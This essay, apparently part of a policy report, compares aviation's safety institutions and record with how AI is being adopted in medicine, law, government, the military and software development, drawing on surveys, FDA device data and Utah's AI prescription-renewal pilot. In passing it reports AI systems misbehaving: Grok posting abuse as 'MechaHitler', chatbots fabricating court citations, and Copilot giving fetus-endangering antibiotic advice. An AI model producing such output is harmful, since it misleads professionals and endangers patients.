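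Nuclear reactors support the claim that reliability can be unknowable better than the claim that it is low. Downer cites estimates that serious meltdowns have happened once in every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, or once per 11 to 32 million hours, far more often than official assessments predicted. Airlines worldwide have a fatal accident about once per 11 million flight hours, so reactors do not look worse by this measure. But the comparison favors reactors, because airliners rarely crash through technical failure, and Downer is trying to explain their technical reliability.

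### How much can other fields borrow?

Downer concludes that manufacturers learned, slowly and at great cost, how to make one kind of aircraft reliable, not complex machines in general. Anyone who wanted the same reliability from a fundamentally different design, even another aircraft, "would have to start almost from the beginning". In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) extends the argument to deep-sea drilling platforms and the systems behind nuclear deterrence. He thinks the success of airliners should make people more doubtful of other technologies that experts call ultra-reliable.

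*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from aviation. It argues that regulators can set numerical safety limits for very complex systems, and that AI regulation lacks such limits. It points to DO-178, the certification standard for aircraft software, and says that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under it. The record is impressive, but Downer could reply that this software also runs on aircraft with stable designs and long service histories. Software may also crash an aircraft by doing exactly what its designers specified, if the specification is wrong, and investigators might not describe that as a software failure.

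*Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper by safety engineers, also criticises the theory that accidents in complex systems are unavoidable as unnecessarily pessimistic. Most of its examples come from aerospace, particularly the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, but it claims that its systems approach to safety applies to most complex systems. That claim is compatible with Downer's argument if the approach makes systems safer but not as safe as airliners.

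Much of airline safety also has little to do with aircraft design. From the late 1970s, airlines trained junior pilots to question a captain's decisions and trained captains to listen. A hospital can teach nurses to challenge surgeons without waiting for surgery to become standardised. Downer's argument is therefore strongest for equipment whose failures are hard to foresee and much weaker for the habits of the people who use it.

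### The industry around the aircraft

A regulator cannot force a company to make every judgement that safety requires. Downer's essay on the door plug gives the example of a rule that new designs should receive far more scrutiny than light modifications, but nobody can define exactly what a light modification is. Manufacturers and airlines therefore need their own reasons to be careful, and the industry's structure has given them several.

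Boeing and Airbus together hold 88 percent of the airliner market, according to the University of St. Thomas' *Economics of a Tragedy*, so a lesson both companies learn can benefit most of the world's airliners. Boeing compiles what it learns from airliners in service in "Design Objectives and Criteria", which its engineers consult when they plan a new airliner. But two firms that dominate a market usually compete hard for share, which gives each a reason to hurry.

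Regulators can ground a fleet. After the crash in Paris, they withdrew Concorde's certificate and kept the fleet grounded for more than a year, until engineers had made extensive changes. Downer describes this as almost unique in modern civil aviation, so the power probably matters more as a threat than in use. It is also easier to use when passengers can travel on other aircraft, as Concorde's passengers could.

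Crash investigators do not work for the airline, the manufacturer or the regulator. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and makes recommendations, while the FAA writes the rules. The NTSB can therefore blame the FAA in its reports. According to a chapter published by Brookings (2016), faith in flying depends on the public learning why an aircraft crashed, because passengers have handed control to the crew and the equipment. If investigators can explain a crash, they can presumably also find a way to prevent the next one.

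Airline deaths are public and easy to count because a crash kills many people in one place and the airline knows who was aboard. A patient who dies because software failed to detect sepsis may appear in the records only as a sepsis death. Hazards that have not yet killed anyone attract much less attention, even in aviation. The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen”* finds it surprisingly common for people in aviation to ignore warnings that a disaster is only a matter of time.

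Airlines also lose business when passengers are afraid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, says that far fewer people would fly if flying were not both faster and safer than other forms of transport. This gives airlines and their suppliers a commercial reason to want safety, as the public does. But in American data, less profitable airlines, particularly small ones, have tended to have more accidents and incidents, which suggests that a company short of money may cut back on safety despite the risk to its reputation.

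Companies outside aviation also fear losing customers. Brundage and colleagues describe the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, in which baby formula containing the chemical melamine put thousands of babies in hospital. Chinese consumers distrusted local milk for at least a decade, which hurt even companies that had done nothing wrong. When one firm's carelessness can harm its rivals, the whole industry may have reason to accept common rules.

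It is hard to tell which of these features are essential. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, according to the economist Nancy Rose, people worried that the good safety record of American jet carriers might have depended on government control of routes and fares. But the worldwide risk of death kept falling by about half per decade. Worldwide figures cannot isolate the effect of an American law, but they make it unlikely that airline safety required controlled fares.

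### Private and military flying

The records of other kinds of flying show that airline safety depends heavily on more than engineering and physics. Brundage and colleagues limit their praise to scheduled commercial flying in developed countries and say that other forms of aviation tend to have much weaker records. In the United States, general aviation, which is mostly private, training and business flying, has had roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours in recent years. That is about a hundred times the rate for airlines worldwide, which have about one per 11 million flight hours.

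Private aircraft have many of the advantages on the list. The FAA certifies them and can ground them, the NTSB investigates their fatal accidents, and owners fly some designs for decades with few changes. But a private crash rarely kills more than a few people and does not drive customers away from a large company. Private pilots also have less training and more often fly alone and from smaller airports. Private flying's worse safety record suggests that a regulator, investigators and stable designs are not enough, but it does not show which of the missing conditions matters most.

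Military flying is a better test of how much design stability matters. Downer says that military aircraft are "orders of magnitude less reliable" than civil ones. Air forces accept untried technology because a small advantage may decide a battle. They have skilled engineers, plenty of money and commanders who can ground a fleet, but they don't keep their designs stable. Airlines benefit because they can adopt a technology after military crews have spent years finding its faults. AI companies have no similar group of users who knowingly accept greater danger so that everyone else can have a more mature product.

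Comparing military with airline flying is also imperfect, because military pilots fly low, in formation and in combat, and secrecy may keep outsiders from studying accidents. Airlines in different countries are easier to compare because they fly largely the same Boeings and Airbuses. Their safety still differs widely, so good aircraft evidently need good institutions to fly safely, though weather, airports and money also differ between countries.

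### Could other industries build the same institutions?

None of these institutions existed when airlines began. In 1926, the United States passed its first federal law on air safety, partly because aircraft makers and operators wanted government rules that would win public confidence. Flying was still dangerous in 1929, when there were 51 fatal commercial accidents, about one for every million miles flown, according to Downer in *Book Review*. He calculates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year.

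Later institutions came from both planning and disaster. Governments agreed to create ICAO in 1944 because they expected international flying to grow after the war and wanted common rules. In 1958, Congress created the agency that became the FAA, after a series of mid-air collisions, including one over the Grand Canyon in 1956 that killed 128 people. In 1967, Congress put the investigation of several kinds of transport accident under one board, the NTSB, within the new Department of Transportation. In 1974, it voted to separate the board from the department so that investigators could freely criticise the department's agencies.

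It took the United States 48 years to get from its first air safety law to a fully independent investigator. Legislators could move much faster for another industry, because they can see what worked in aviation. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines how to govern AI systems while they are in use, discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to add independent investigators to the European Union's rules on AI incidents and to separate reporting from liability, so that companies would have less to fear from reporting their mistakes.

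But a country can copy the institutions and still lack the practices that Downer thinks make them effective. The United States has a nuclear regulator with duties much like the FAA's, but too few reactors, of too many kinds, to learn as airlines do. Legislators can require companies to report accidents, but they would find it much harder to make companies keep a design that competitors had already improved on. Airliner manufacturers have often kept such designs voluntarily because they saw unreliability as a commercial disaster.

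### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation can lose these conditions too. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down when it detected a possible stall, a loss of lift that can make an aircraft fall.

The 737 was one of the most thoroughly tested designs in service, so by Downer's account its new version should have been safe. But the MCAS software was new to the 737, and the regulator, the FAA, did not examine it closely. According to Insurance Journal (2020), Boeing officials mentioned the software to the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but emphasised the larger engines and other changes. Communications of the ACM reports that Boeing's self-certification led to MCAS being classed as not critical to safety. A long record can thus become dangerous if people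 conclude from it that a change is too small to need much checking.

The FAA had come to rely heavily on Boeing employees who acted as the agency's representatives and certified their own company's work. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the aircraft's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS. Brundage and colleagues give a higher figure, 96 percent of the parts. They also report that in internal surveys, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure from managers and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

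Regulators did respond, but late. After the second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, the FAA at first defended the MAX, then grounded it three days later under great pressure from safety officials in other countries. Having many national regulators helped, because the others did not have to accept the FAA's judgement. Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it would not activate repeatedly and made extensive changes to the flight-control computer. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that, even then, Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

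In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers. Improvements to FAA oversight were slow. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) quotes the Transportation Department's inspector general as saying that "much work remains". The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations but scheduled 13 of them for completion between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025.

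In January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway broke off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had not fitted the bolts meant to hold it. Nobody died. Downer finds the failure ominous because it was ordinary. A manufacturer ought to notice missing bolts, even if its tests can miss a rare interaction between materials. He cautions against drawing large conclusions from a few cases, but thinks Boeing may have become less willing to make costly choices whose benefits take decades to appear.

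Even so, IATA's five-year safety averages have improved since before the MAX crashes. The safeguards may be stronger than the Boeing story suggests, or the damage may take time to show, since an airliner designed today could still be flying in thirty years.

### Checking AI against the conditions

AI lacks several of these conditions and has others only in part. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside assessment of the most capable AI systems was voluntary, that few developers took part, and that assessors depended on the companies' goodwill. Most assessors had little more access than the public. They assessed a system at one moment and did not indicate how long their results would remain valid.

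Rapid change makes that last problem worse. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) recommends aviation's reporting rules as an example, but says that checking a model before release is difficult because AI keeps changing. People also disagree more about what to measure in a model than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. Aviation's certification methods do not fit machine learning well, but *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that some of aviation's requirements could apply to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, because those documents change only when someone revises them.

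The table compares airlines with AI in fields where mistakes are costly. The entries for AI are broad judgements, and a hospital device that a regulator has approved would do better on several of them than a general chatbot.

| Condition | Airlines | AI in consequential domains |
|---|---|---|
| Service experience | Millions of recorded flights on similar aircraft | Heavy use, but many failures go unrecorded |
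| Design stability | Strong | Weak, because developers replace models often |
| Recursive practice | Long established | Partial, and a lesson from one model may not fit the next |
| Few manufacturers | Two firms dominate | Few frontier developers, but many firms build on their models |
| Power to ground a fleet | Yes | For some products, such as medical devices |
| Independent investigators | Yes | Mostly absent |
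| Public, countable deaths | Yes | Seldom, because harm is scattered and hard to attribute |
| Loss of frightened customers | Strong, though weaker when money is short | Uneven, because patients and defendants rarely choose the system |

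## The case that most users of AI accept far less assurance

AI could spread quickly without any of the conditions in that table if its users don't demand reliability close to an airliner's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress in AI, argues that many users don't. Its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they studied the most conservative adopters, such as hospitals buying prediction software, when the most aggressive adopters will set the pace.

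The reply's first example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In 2025, after an update that the reply describes as untested, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it offline, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. Regulators took much longer to let Concorde fly again after its crash. But Grok's wrong answers seldom put anyone in physical danger, so the episode is better evidence of what people forgive in a free convenience than of what they would forgive in a hospital.

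### Adoption without approval

In the 2010s, an institution had to agree to adopt prediction software before it could be used, and even the boldest hospitals are fairly careful. To install a sepsis alarm, a hospital's medical director had to sit through long meetings, pay the developer millions of dollars, hire technicians to connect the software to the hospital's records, and send doctors for training.

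A doctor can type a treatment plan into a general chatbot and ask whether anything looks dangerous, and the hospital may never know. Because the chatbot accepts ordinary language and can discuss almost any subject, a professional can consult it much as a lawyer consults a paralegal. The AI Futures Project thinks this is why millions of people use chatbots voluntarily, often against company policy, whereas very few would have known how to install or apply a statistical risk model.

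The slow forecast relies on Narayanan and Kapoor's feedback loop, which needs someone who can limit the size of each trial. A hospital can test a sepsis alarm on one ward before extending it to ten. But a chatbot developer can release a new version to all its users at once, and each user then decides how far to trust it.

According to the reply, the most important adopters are AI developers, governments (especially politicians and their staff) and armed forces. Of these, developers matter most because the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years of 2025. Developers face little regulation and are skilled at using their own products, so they could adopt each new model at once. If that produced extremely capable systems, slow adoption by hospitals would hardly affect the forecast.

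That partly changes the subject, because the aviation analogy is about fields where mistakes are costly. A patient in a cautious hospital gains or loses little when an AI company adopts its own model, unless the result later changes medicine or its regulation. According to the reply, such changes are likely, because superintelligent systems could help developers persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. But that depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, which evidence about the assurance people demand today cannot settle.

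### Medical devices cleared by resemblance

Medicine should be the field where this case is hardest to make, since Narayanan and Kapoor cite American supervision of medical devices as a reason to expect AI to spread slowly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does supervise AI devices, but its usual procedure requires much less evidence than the word "supervision" suggests.

A manufacturer can get FDA clearance for a new medical device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This route, known as 510(k), does not generally require clinical testing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the public records of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 97.1 percent of which had come through 510(k). According to the records, 505 devices had a study of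 clinical performance and 218 did not, while the other 180 were unclear. Only 12 devices had a randomised study.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI medical device authorised by 5 December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, or 2.5 percent. Of those 34, 28 were tested mainly on diagnostic accuracy or another technical measure, three on how they affected workflow, and three on outcomes that directly affect patients, such as death, serious illness or ability to function. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

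These counts probably make the evidence look thinner than it is. The researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that hospitals ran after clearance. epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) adds that the method leaves out manufacturers' undisclosed tests. A trial that counted deaths would also be excessive for a program that only measures something in an image. Still, a hospital will usually find no public trial that tests whether a cleared device helps patients.

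Devices without a reported clinical study also seem to be recalled more often after clearance. In Windecker and colleagues' counts, manufacturers had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices that declared no study, compared with 2.6 percent of those that reported one. Much of this gap may be due to hardware rather than to studies weeding out bad devices. Devices that included hardware had a recall rate of about 12 percent, compared with about 2 percent for those that were only software. The figures do not show how many of the hardware devices had studies.

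Downer thinks the FAA really assesses airliners by their resemblance to older ones, and the 510(k) route looks surprisingly similar. But an older airliner has a long service record, whereas an earlier AI device may itself have been cleared because it resembled another device, and perhaps nobody has measured how any of them affected patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that gaps in the evidence can then pass from one device to the next. Windecker and colleagues note that the rules even allow a manufacturer to compare its device with one that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

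So regulators can grant permission quickly, and the number of authorised devices has grown fast. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 on the FDA's latest list, up from 1,451 a year earlier. But an authorised device is not necessarily widely used, and the list does not show how many hospitals use each one.

None of those devices uses generative AI or a large language model. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA regulates only some of the AI used in health care as medical devices. The FDA has asked for public comments on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. Doctors who ask a general chatbot about a patient are therefore using a product that the FDA has not cleared for that purpose.

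### How many doctors ask a chatbot?

The reply's main statistic on medicine, that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, comes from a 2024 poll by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for physicians. The poll had 107 respondents, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024). The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) reports that only physicians who already used general-purpose language models could take part. The 76 percent is therefore a share of existing users, and it covers all such models, not just ChatGPT.

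DailyAI's *AI in the doctor's office* (2024) reports that 20 percent of 1,006 British general practitioners surveyed used generative AI at work. If the same share of American doctors used it, the 76 percent of users in the American poll would come to about 15 percent of all doctors. The two countries may differ, but the calculation shows how far off the headline figure could be. A physician in the San Francisco Bay Area who co-wrote the reply says that 76 percent feels right to him, which is some evidence about his colleagues but very little about doctors elsewhere.

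Larger surveys give lower figures for diagnosis and clinical decisions. The table includes 2025 results from the publisher Elsevier, as reported in FOX 13 News' *Americans using AI to diagnose health issues, study finds*, and results from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
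| Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, 2024 | 107 physicians, all users of general language models | Use in clinical decisions | 76% |
| British general practitioners, 2024 | 1,006 doctors | Any use of generative AI in practice | 20% |
| Elsevier, 2025 | 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries | Use in clinical decisions | Under 20% |
| American Medical Association, 2026 | 1,342 American physicians | Help with diagnosis | 17% |
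| American Medical Association, 2026 | The same physicians | At least one of 17 listed uses | 72% |

The American Medical Association's own headline figure is higher still, at 81 percent. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, calls it a "use rate", but it also counts awareness. It seems to add the 72 percent who use AI for something to another 9 percent who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

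The share of physicians using AI for diagnosis rose only from 12 percent in 2024 to 17 percent in early 2026, but the share using it to summarise medical research and standards of care rose from 13 to 39 percent. A doctor who reads such a summary to find the recommended treatment may act on it the same day. If these summaries count as clinical advice, the 2026 figures support the reply's claim of rapid adoption much better than the 2024 statistic it cites.

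OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI tool that answers from published research, estimates that 40 percent of American doctors use the tool every day. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the survey, because nearly every doctor who uses AI for research summaries would have to be using this one product daily.

Patients use AI with less supervision than doctors do. The AI Futures Project cites Reddit users who advise one another to skip the doctor and ask ChatGPT. In the American Medical Association survey, 30 percent of doctors thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8 percent said most of their patients told them so. These figures are doctors' guesses about their patients. Nearly half of the doctors would rarely or never want patients to use AI to interpret pathology results, but a patient who has the results can paste them into a chatbot anyway.

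### Prescriptions in Utah

So far, a person has usually made the final medical decision. In January 2026, Utah announced a programme that would let an AI system renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system can legally take part in such a decision. To allow this, the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the developer, Doctronic, as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms. The programme covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

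The programme does begin cautiously. According to Fortune (2026), it leaves out painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. After that, the AI can work independently, and reviewers check a random 10 percent of cases.

Even if all 250 renewals in a category turned out to be correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, because a system with that rate would get through 250 cases without a mistake roughly one time in twenty. An error that happened once in 10,000 renewals would probably not appear in the first 250, and the 10 percent sample taken afterward would include one only about once in every 100,000 renewals. This level of assurance may be adequate for renewing a familiar blood-pressure drug, but nobody would accept it for a critical system on an airliner.

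The early results also fell short of Doctronic's advance claim that its system matched doctors' decisions 99.2 percent of the time. In the pilot's first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. They therefore disagreed with the system in about 6.5 percent of all cases, not counting any disagreements over the other 28 percent. The sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone. At that point, doctors were still reviewing the system's work, and the state had begun an independent review.

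Both sides can use this case. The step-by-step rollout resembles the loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, with a human covering for the machine's mistakes at first. But a government suspended an existing rule so that the trial could start, and it set the first step at hundreds of cases. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah said the pilot had blindsided them, so the most cautious people in the system evidently did not set its pace.

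### Law, government and armed forces

Lawyers took up AI without waiting for anyone to certify it. The AI Futures Project cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. So rapid a rise suggests that many had only just started, and the figure doesn't distinguish between drafting arguments with AI and using it to tidy up emails.

Some lawyers have cited court cases that do not exist and then had to admit that a chatbot had invented them. These incidents show that professionals do not always check what they sign, even when checking would take a few minutes in a legal database. We cannot infer from them how often this happens, because a judge or an opponent can expose an invented case unusually easily, while a chatbot's weak argument built on real cases may pass for ordinary bad lawyering.

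Courts ordinarily hold lawyers responsible for their filings, whatever software helped write them. A profession with this rule can adopt a tool immediately and punish misuse later, while an airline must wait for approval. Fear of punishment may still make lawyers careful, but each lawyer decides how much to slow down.

The evidence on government is weaker. The reply cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. *Has AI Use Reached an Inflection Point, or Not?* (2026) reports a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which 26 percent of all American employees used AI at least a few times a week. Government employees may be about twice as likely to use AI this often, but a difference that large could also come from how the surveys chose their respondents. Neither figure measures the use of AI for decisions that mattered.

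The reply's most striking example is the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025. Critics noticed that the arithmetic made little economic sense but matched what four popular AI models recommended when asked how to calculate tariffs. The government denied using AI and did not say who had done the calculation. The match is suggestive, but officials could have found the same simple formula themselves, since language models tend to suggest familiar methods. The example shows only that people found the story believable, unless it is true, in which case one short session with a chatbot affected trade worth enormous sums.

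Some parts of government adopt technology very slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the evident cost. A minister's adviser can open a chatbot in a minute, but replacing a national control system requires money, contracts and agreement among many organisations. A single figure for government adoption of AI means little because it covers both kinds of change.

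The argument that armed forces will accept less assurance relies on contracts worth $800 million that the American Defense Department signed in 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The contracts show that the department means to use AI, but not what for or how much proof it will want before relying on the results. But air forces accept far less reliable aircraft than airlines do, so if aviation is a guide, we should expect armed forces to adopt AI before it is dependable.

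### Software and the standards of AI developers

Programmers have gone further than doctors or lawyers. The AI Futures Project reports that 62 percent of programmers in a survey by the website Stack Overflow used AI for coding, and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI wrote 30 percent of the company's code. Those figures date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026.

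Companies supply such figures themselves, and the figures include AI-written code that people have checked. Code counts as merged once a team accepts it into the shared codebase, normally after tests and often after a colleague's review. Review gets harder as the volume of code grows, though. The company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, claimed a million daily users and almost a billion lines of generated code a day, or about a thousand lines per user, although users may throw much of it away. Programmers can usually test code before release and undo a bad change afterwards, so they have less reason than a surgeon to demand proof in advance, although this advantage shrinks when the code runs a hospital's drug pumps.

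Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, also largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. They rate its dangers in words, such as "High" and "Critical" on OpenAI's scale for cyber attacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Axios reported that the company began releasing the model within days, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

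A rating like this describes how much harm a model could help someone do, not how often the model makes a mistake in ordinary use or how often its safeguards fail. An aviation regulator wants that kind of failure rate for a critical system. A hospital can't use a "High" or "Critical" rating for cyber attacks to estimate how often a chatbot will recommend a dangerous dose.

Developers can also change the standards they set for themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The FAA decides whether Boeing's aircraft may carry passengers, so Boeing cannot skip certification when Airbus is close behind. A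 developer that writes its own rules can make caution depend on its rivals' progress, although developers do sometimes stop, as OpenAI did later in 2026 when it paused more than once and withheld a release.

### Advice, decisions and depth of use

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that most of these examples show people using AI rather than relying on it. Even in a high-risk profession, they argue, most tasks are mundane. A doctor may use AI to transcribe dictated notes, which poses little risk to the patient. Asking for a second opinion on a diagnosis is more serious but still sensible, because even a tool that is often wrong can help a doctor notice a mistake. They do not expect doctors to let ChatGPT make their decisions, given malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices.

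This means the 76 percent figure gives the case almost no support. In the same poll, 97 percent of the physicians said they did at least some vetting of the AI's output, most often with clinical decision support tools. Most of the figures for lawyers and programmers also describe people who are supposed to check the work. An airline pilot who glances at an experimental weather program is in much the same position if they would have looked at the approved forecast anyway.

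The distinction depends on someone actually doing the check. Suppose a doctor and a chatbot each miss one dangerous drug interaction in twenty, and their misses are unrelated. If the doctor always looks independently, both will miss only one interaction in 400. If the doctor trusts the chatbot without looking in half of the cases, about one in 38 will be missed. If the doctor never looks, one in twenty will be missed, the same as with no chatbot. As with spare engines, the gain is smaller if both tend to fail in the same cases.

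Manufacturers rarely test how well doctors and software work together. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a systematic review, found that only 8 percent of 717 authorised radiology devices with available documents had been tested with a human in the loop. If a regulator accepts weaker proof because a radiologist will check the output, it should ask for evidence of how well radiologists check it.

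Several examples still count when advice is distinguished from decisions. Patients who follow a chatbot's advice instead of seeing a doctor have no professional to check it. Lawyers who file invented cases have turned AI's advice into a decision by failing to read it. Utah's programme will openly delegate the decision to AI if it moves beyond its first phase. The tariff story would also count if anyone confirmed it. These examples don't show that medicine and law as a whole have already handed their decisions over to AI, but they do refute the idea that safety concerns always hold people back where mistakes are costly.

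Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can use AI often without using it deeply. Access to chatbots can spread much faster than skilled or regular use, because anyone with a phone can try one for free. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* claims that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, but it compares AI with earlier technologies in American households, which had to buy a personal computer to use one. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. In Gallup's survey, 12 percent of American employees used AI every day at the end of 2025, and 49 percent never used it at work.

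The reply is that time spent doesn't measure importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has changed how they shop. That seems right for some decisions. A doctor needs only a moment to get a dose wrong, so hours of use are a poor measure of the harm AI could do. The reply is less convincing about how a whole profession changes. A hospital has to redesign its work before AI can do much of it, and hours of use are a reasonable first measure of how far that redesign has gone.

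### Compared with human error

Perhaps users accept less assurance because they compare AI with their other options rather than with an airliner's safety record. A chatbot that gives medical advice competes with tired doctors, rushed appointments and search engines. Demanding one error in a billion from it would set a standard that no doctor has ever met, and might deny people a useful tool while they kept suffering from human mistakes.

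Some evidence supports the comparison with aviation. Physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used standards developed for assessing physicians to compare a chatbot's clinical reasoning with that of doctors. The chatbot's median score was 10 out of 10, compared with 9 for senior doctors and 8 for doctors in training. But the American Hospital Association reports that the chatbot also reasoned incorrectly significantly more often than the trainees did. A high median doesn't rule out more frequent bad answers, which cause most of the harm in medicine.

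AI can also fail where a doctor would not. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the publisher Wolters Kluwer, asked Microsoft's Copilot how to treat an imaginary patient with a urinary infection and deliberately left out that she was pregnant. Copilot recommended antibiotics that could have harmed the fetus, without asking about pregnancy as a careful doctor would have. This was one informal test of a 2024 product, and newer models may well ask, but a fair comparison has to account for doctors asking about things that patients don't think to mention.

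The comparison with human error is therefore a good reason to reject an airliner's standard for most uses of AI, but someone still has to measure both error rates on the same kind of patient. Utah's figures show only how often Doctronic's system and its doctors agree, so a case counts as a success even when both wrongly renew a prescription. To show that the AI is better than the doctors, someone would have to follow the patients and find out which renewals harmed them.

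## Did airlines wait for reliability before carrying passengers?

Airlines sold tickets long before anyone could show that flying was safe. The slow forecast for AI is based on the opposite assumption, that people came to trust and use airlines after flying had become reliable. According to the FAA's official chronology, Western Air Express began regular passenger flights between Los Angeles and Salt Lake City on 23 May 1926. President Coolidge had signed the first federal air safety law three days earlier, and the government did not issue its first type certificate until ten months later.

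### The mail pilots

Government pilots tried out many of the early routes by flying the mail. Of the roughly 230 men who flew for the Post Office between 1918 and 1927, 32 (about one in seven) died in crashes, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The USPS has put the deaths at 35 pilots for 1918–1926, while the Associated Press' *Daredevils Flew by the Seat of Their Pants* (1993) counts 43 pilots and mechanics killed, and 6,500 forced landings in the first five years.

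The pilots sat in open cockpits and navigated by maps strapped to their legs. Air Mail Pioneers' *Fatalities in the Line of Duty* lists the causes of the deaths. One pilot lost control in fog, another hit a tree while trying to land in poor visibility, and a third was new to his type of aircraft. USPS (2016) says that trial and error and the pilots' daily experience of bad weather gradually led to safer aircraft.

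People who posted letters did not share this danger. The air mail therefore shows that an institution will use a dangerous technology when its workers accept the risk, but it shows little about how much risk the public would accept.

Airlines soon carried passengers as well as mail. Private contractors took over the last government route in 1927, and mail payments became the young airlines' main income. In May 1930, the Post Office tried to encourage passenger travel by ordering airlines to fit at least two passenger seats in every mail plane that flew by day. The year before, commercial flying had 51 fatal accidents, about one per million miles. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department began requiring interstate passenger airlines to get a certificate showing that they had suitable aircraft, crews and ground staff.

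### Traffic and risk

No single official series covers both passengers and deaths from the 1920s to the present, so the table combines several sources. The 1929 figures come from the accident count and rate above and may include a wider range of commercial flying than the later rows. The 1939 and 1946 figures use totals from Time's *Science* (1940) and *Transport*. The 1960 to 2010 figures for American airlines come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*, and the worldwide figures come from Cirium's *Flying safer than ever*. An aircraft-mile is one aircraft flying one mile, and a passenger-mile is one passenger travelling one mile.

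| Period | Airlines | Use | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 to 1960 | United States | About 51 million to 1,130 million aircraft-miles | About 1,000 to 15 fatal accidents per billion aircraft-miles |
| 1939 to 1946 | United States | 0.73 billion to 7 billion passenger-miles | 12 to 11 passenger deaths per billion passenger-miles |
| 1960 to 1970 | United States | 1,130 million to 2,685 million aircraft-miles | 15 to 3.0 fatal accidents per billion aircraft-miles |
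| 1970 to 1990 | United States | 2,685 million to 4,948 million aircraft-miles | 3.0 to 1.2 fatal accidents per billion aircraft-miles |
| 1990 to 2010 | United States | 4,948 million to 7,538 million aircraft-miles | 1.2 to 0.1 fatal accidents per billion aircraft-miles |
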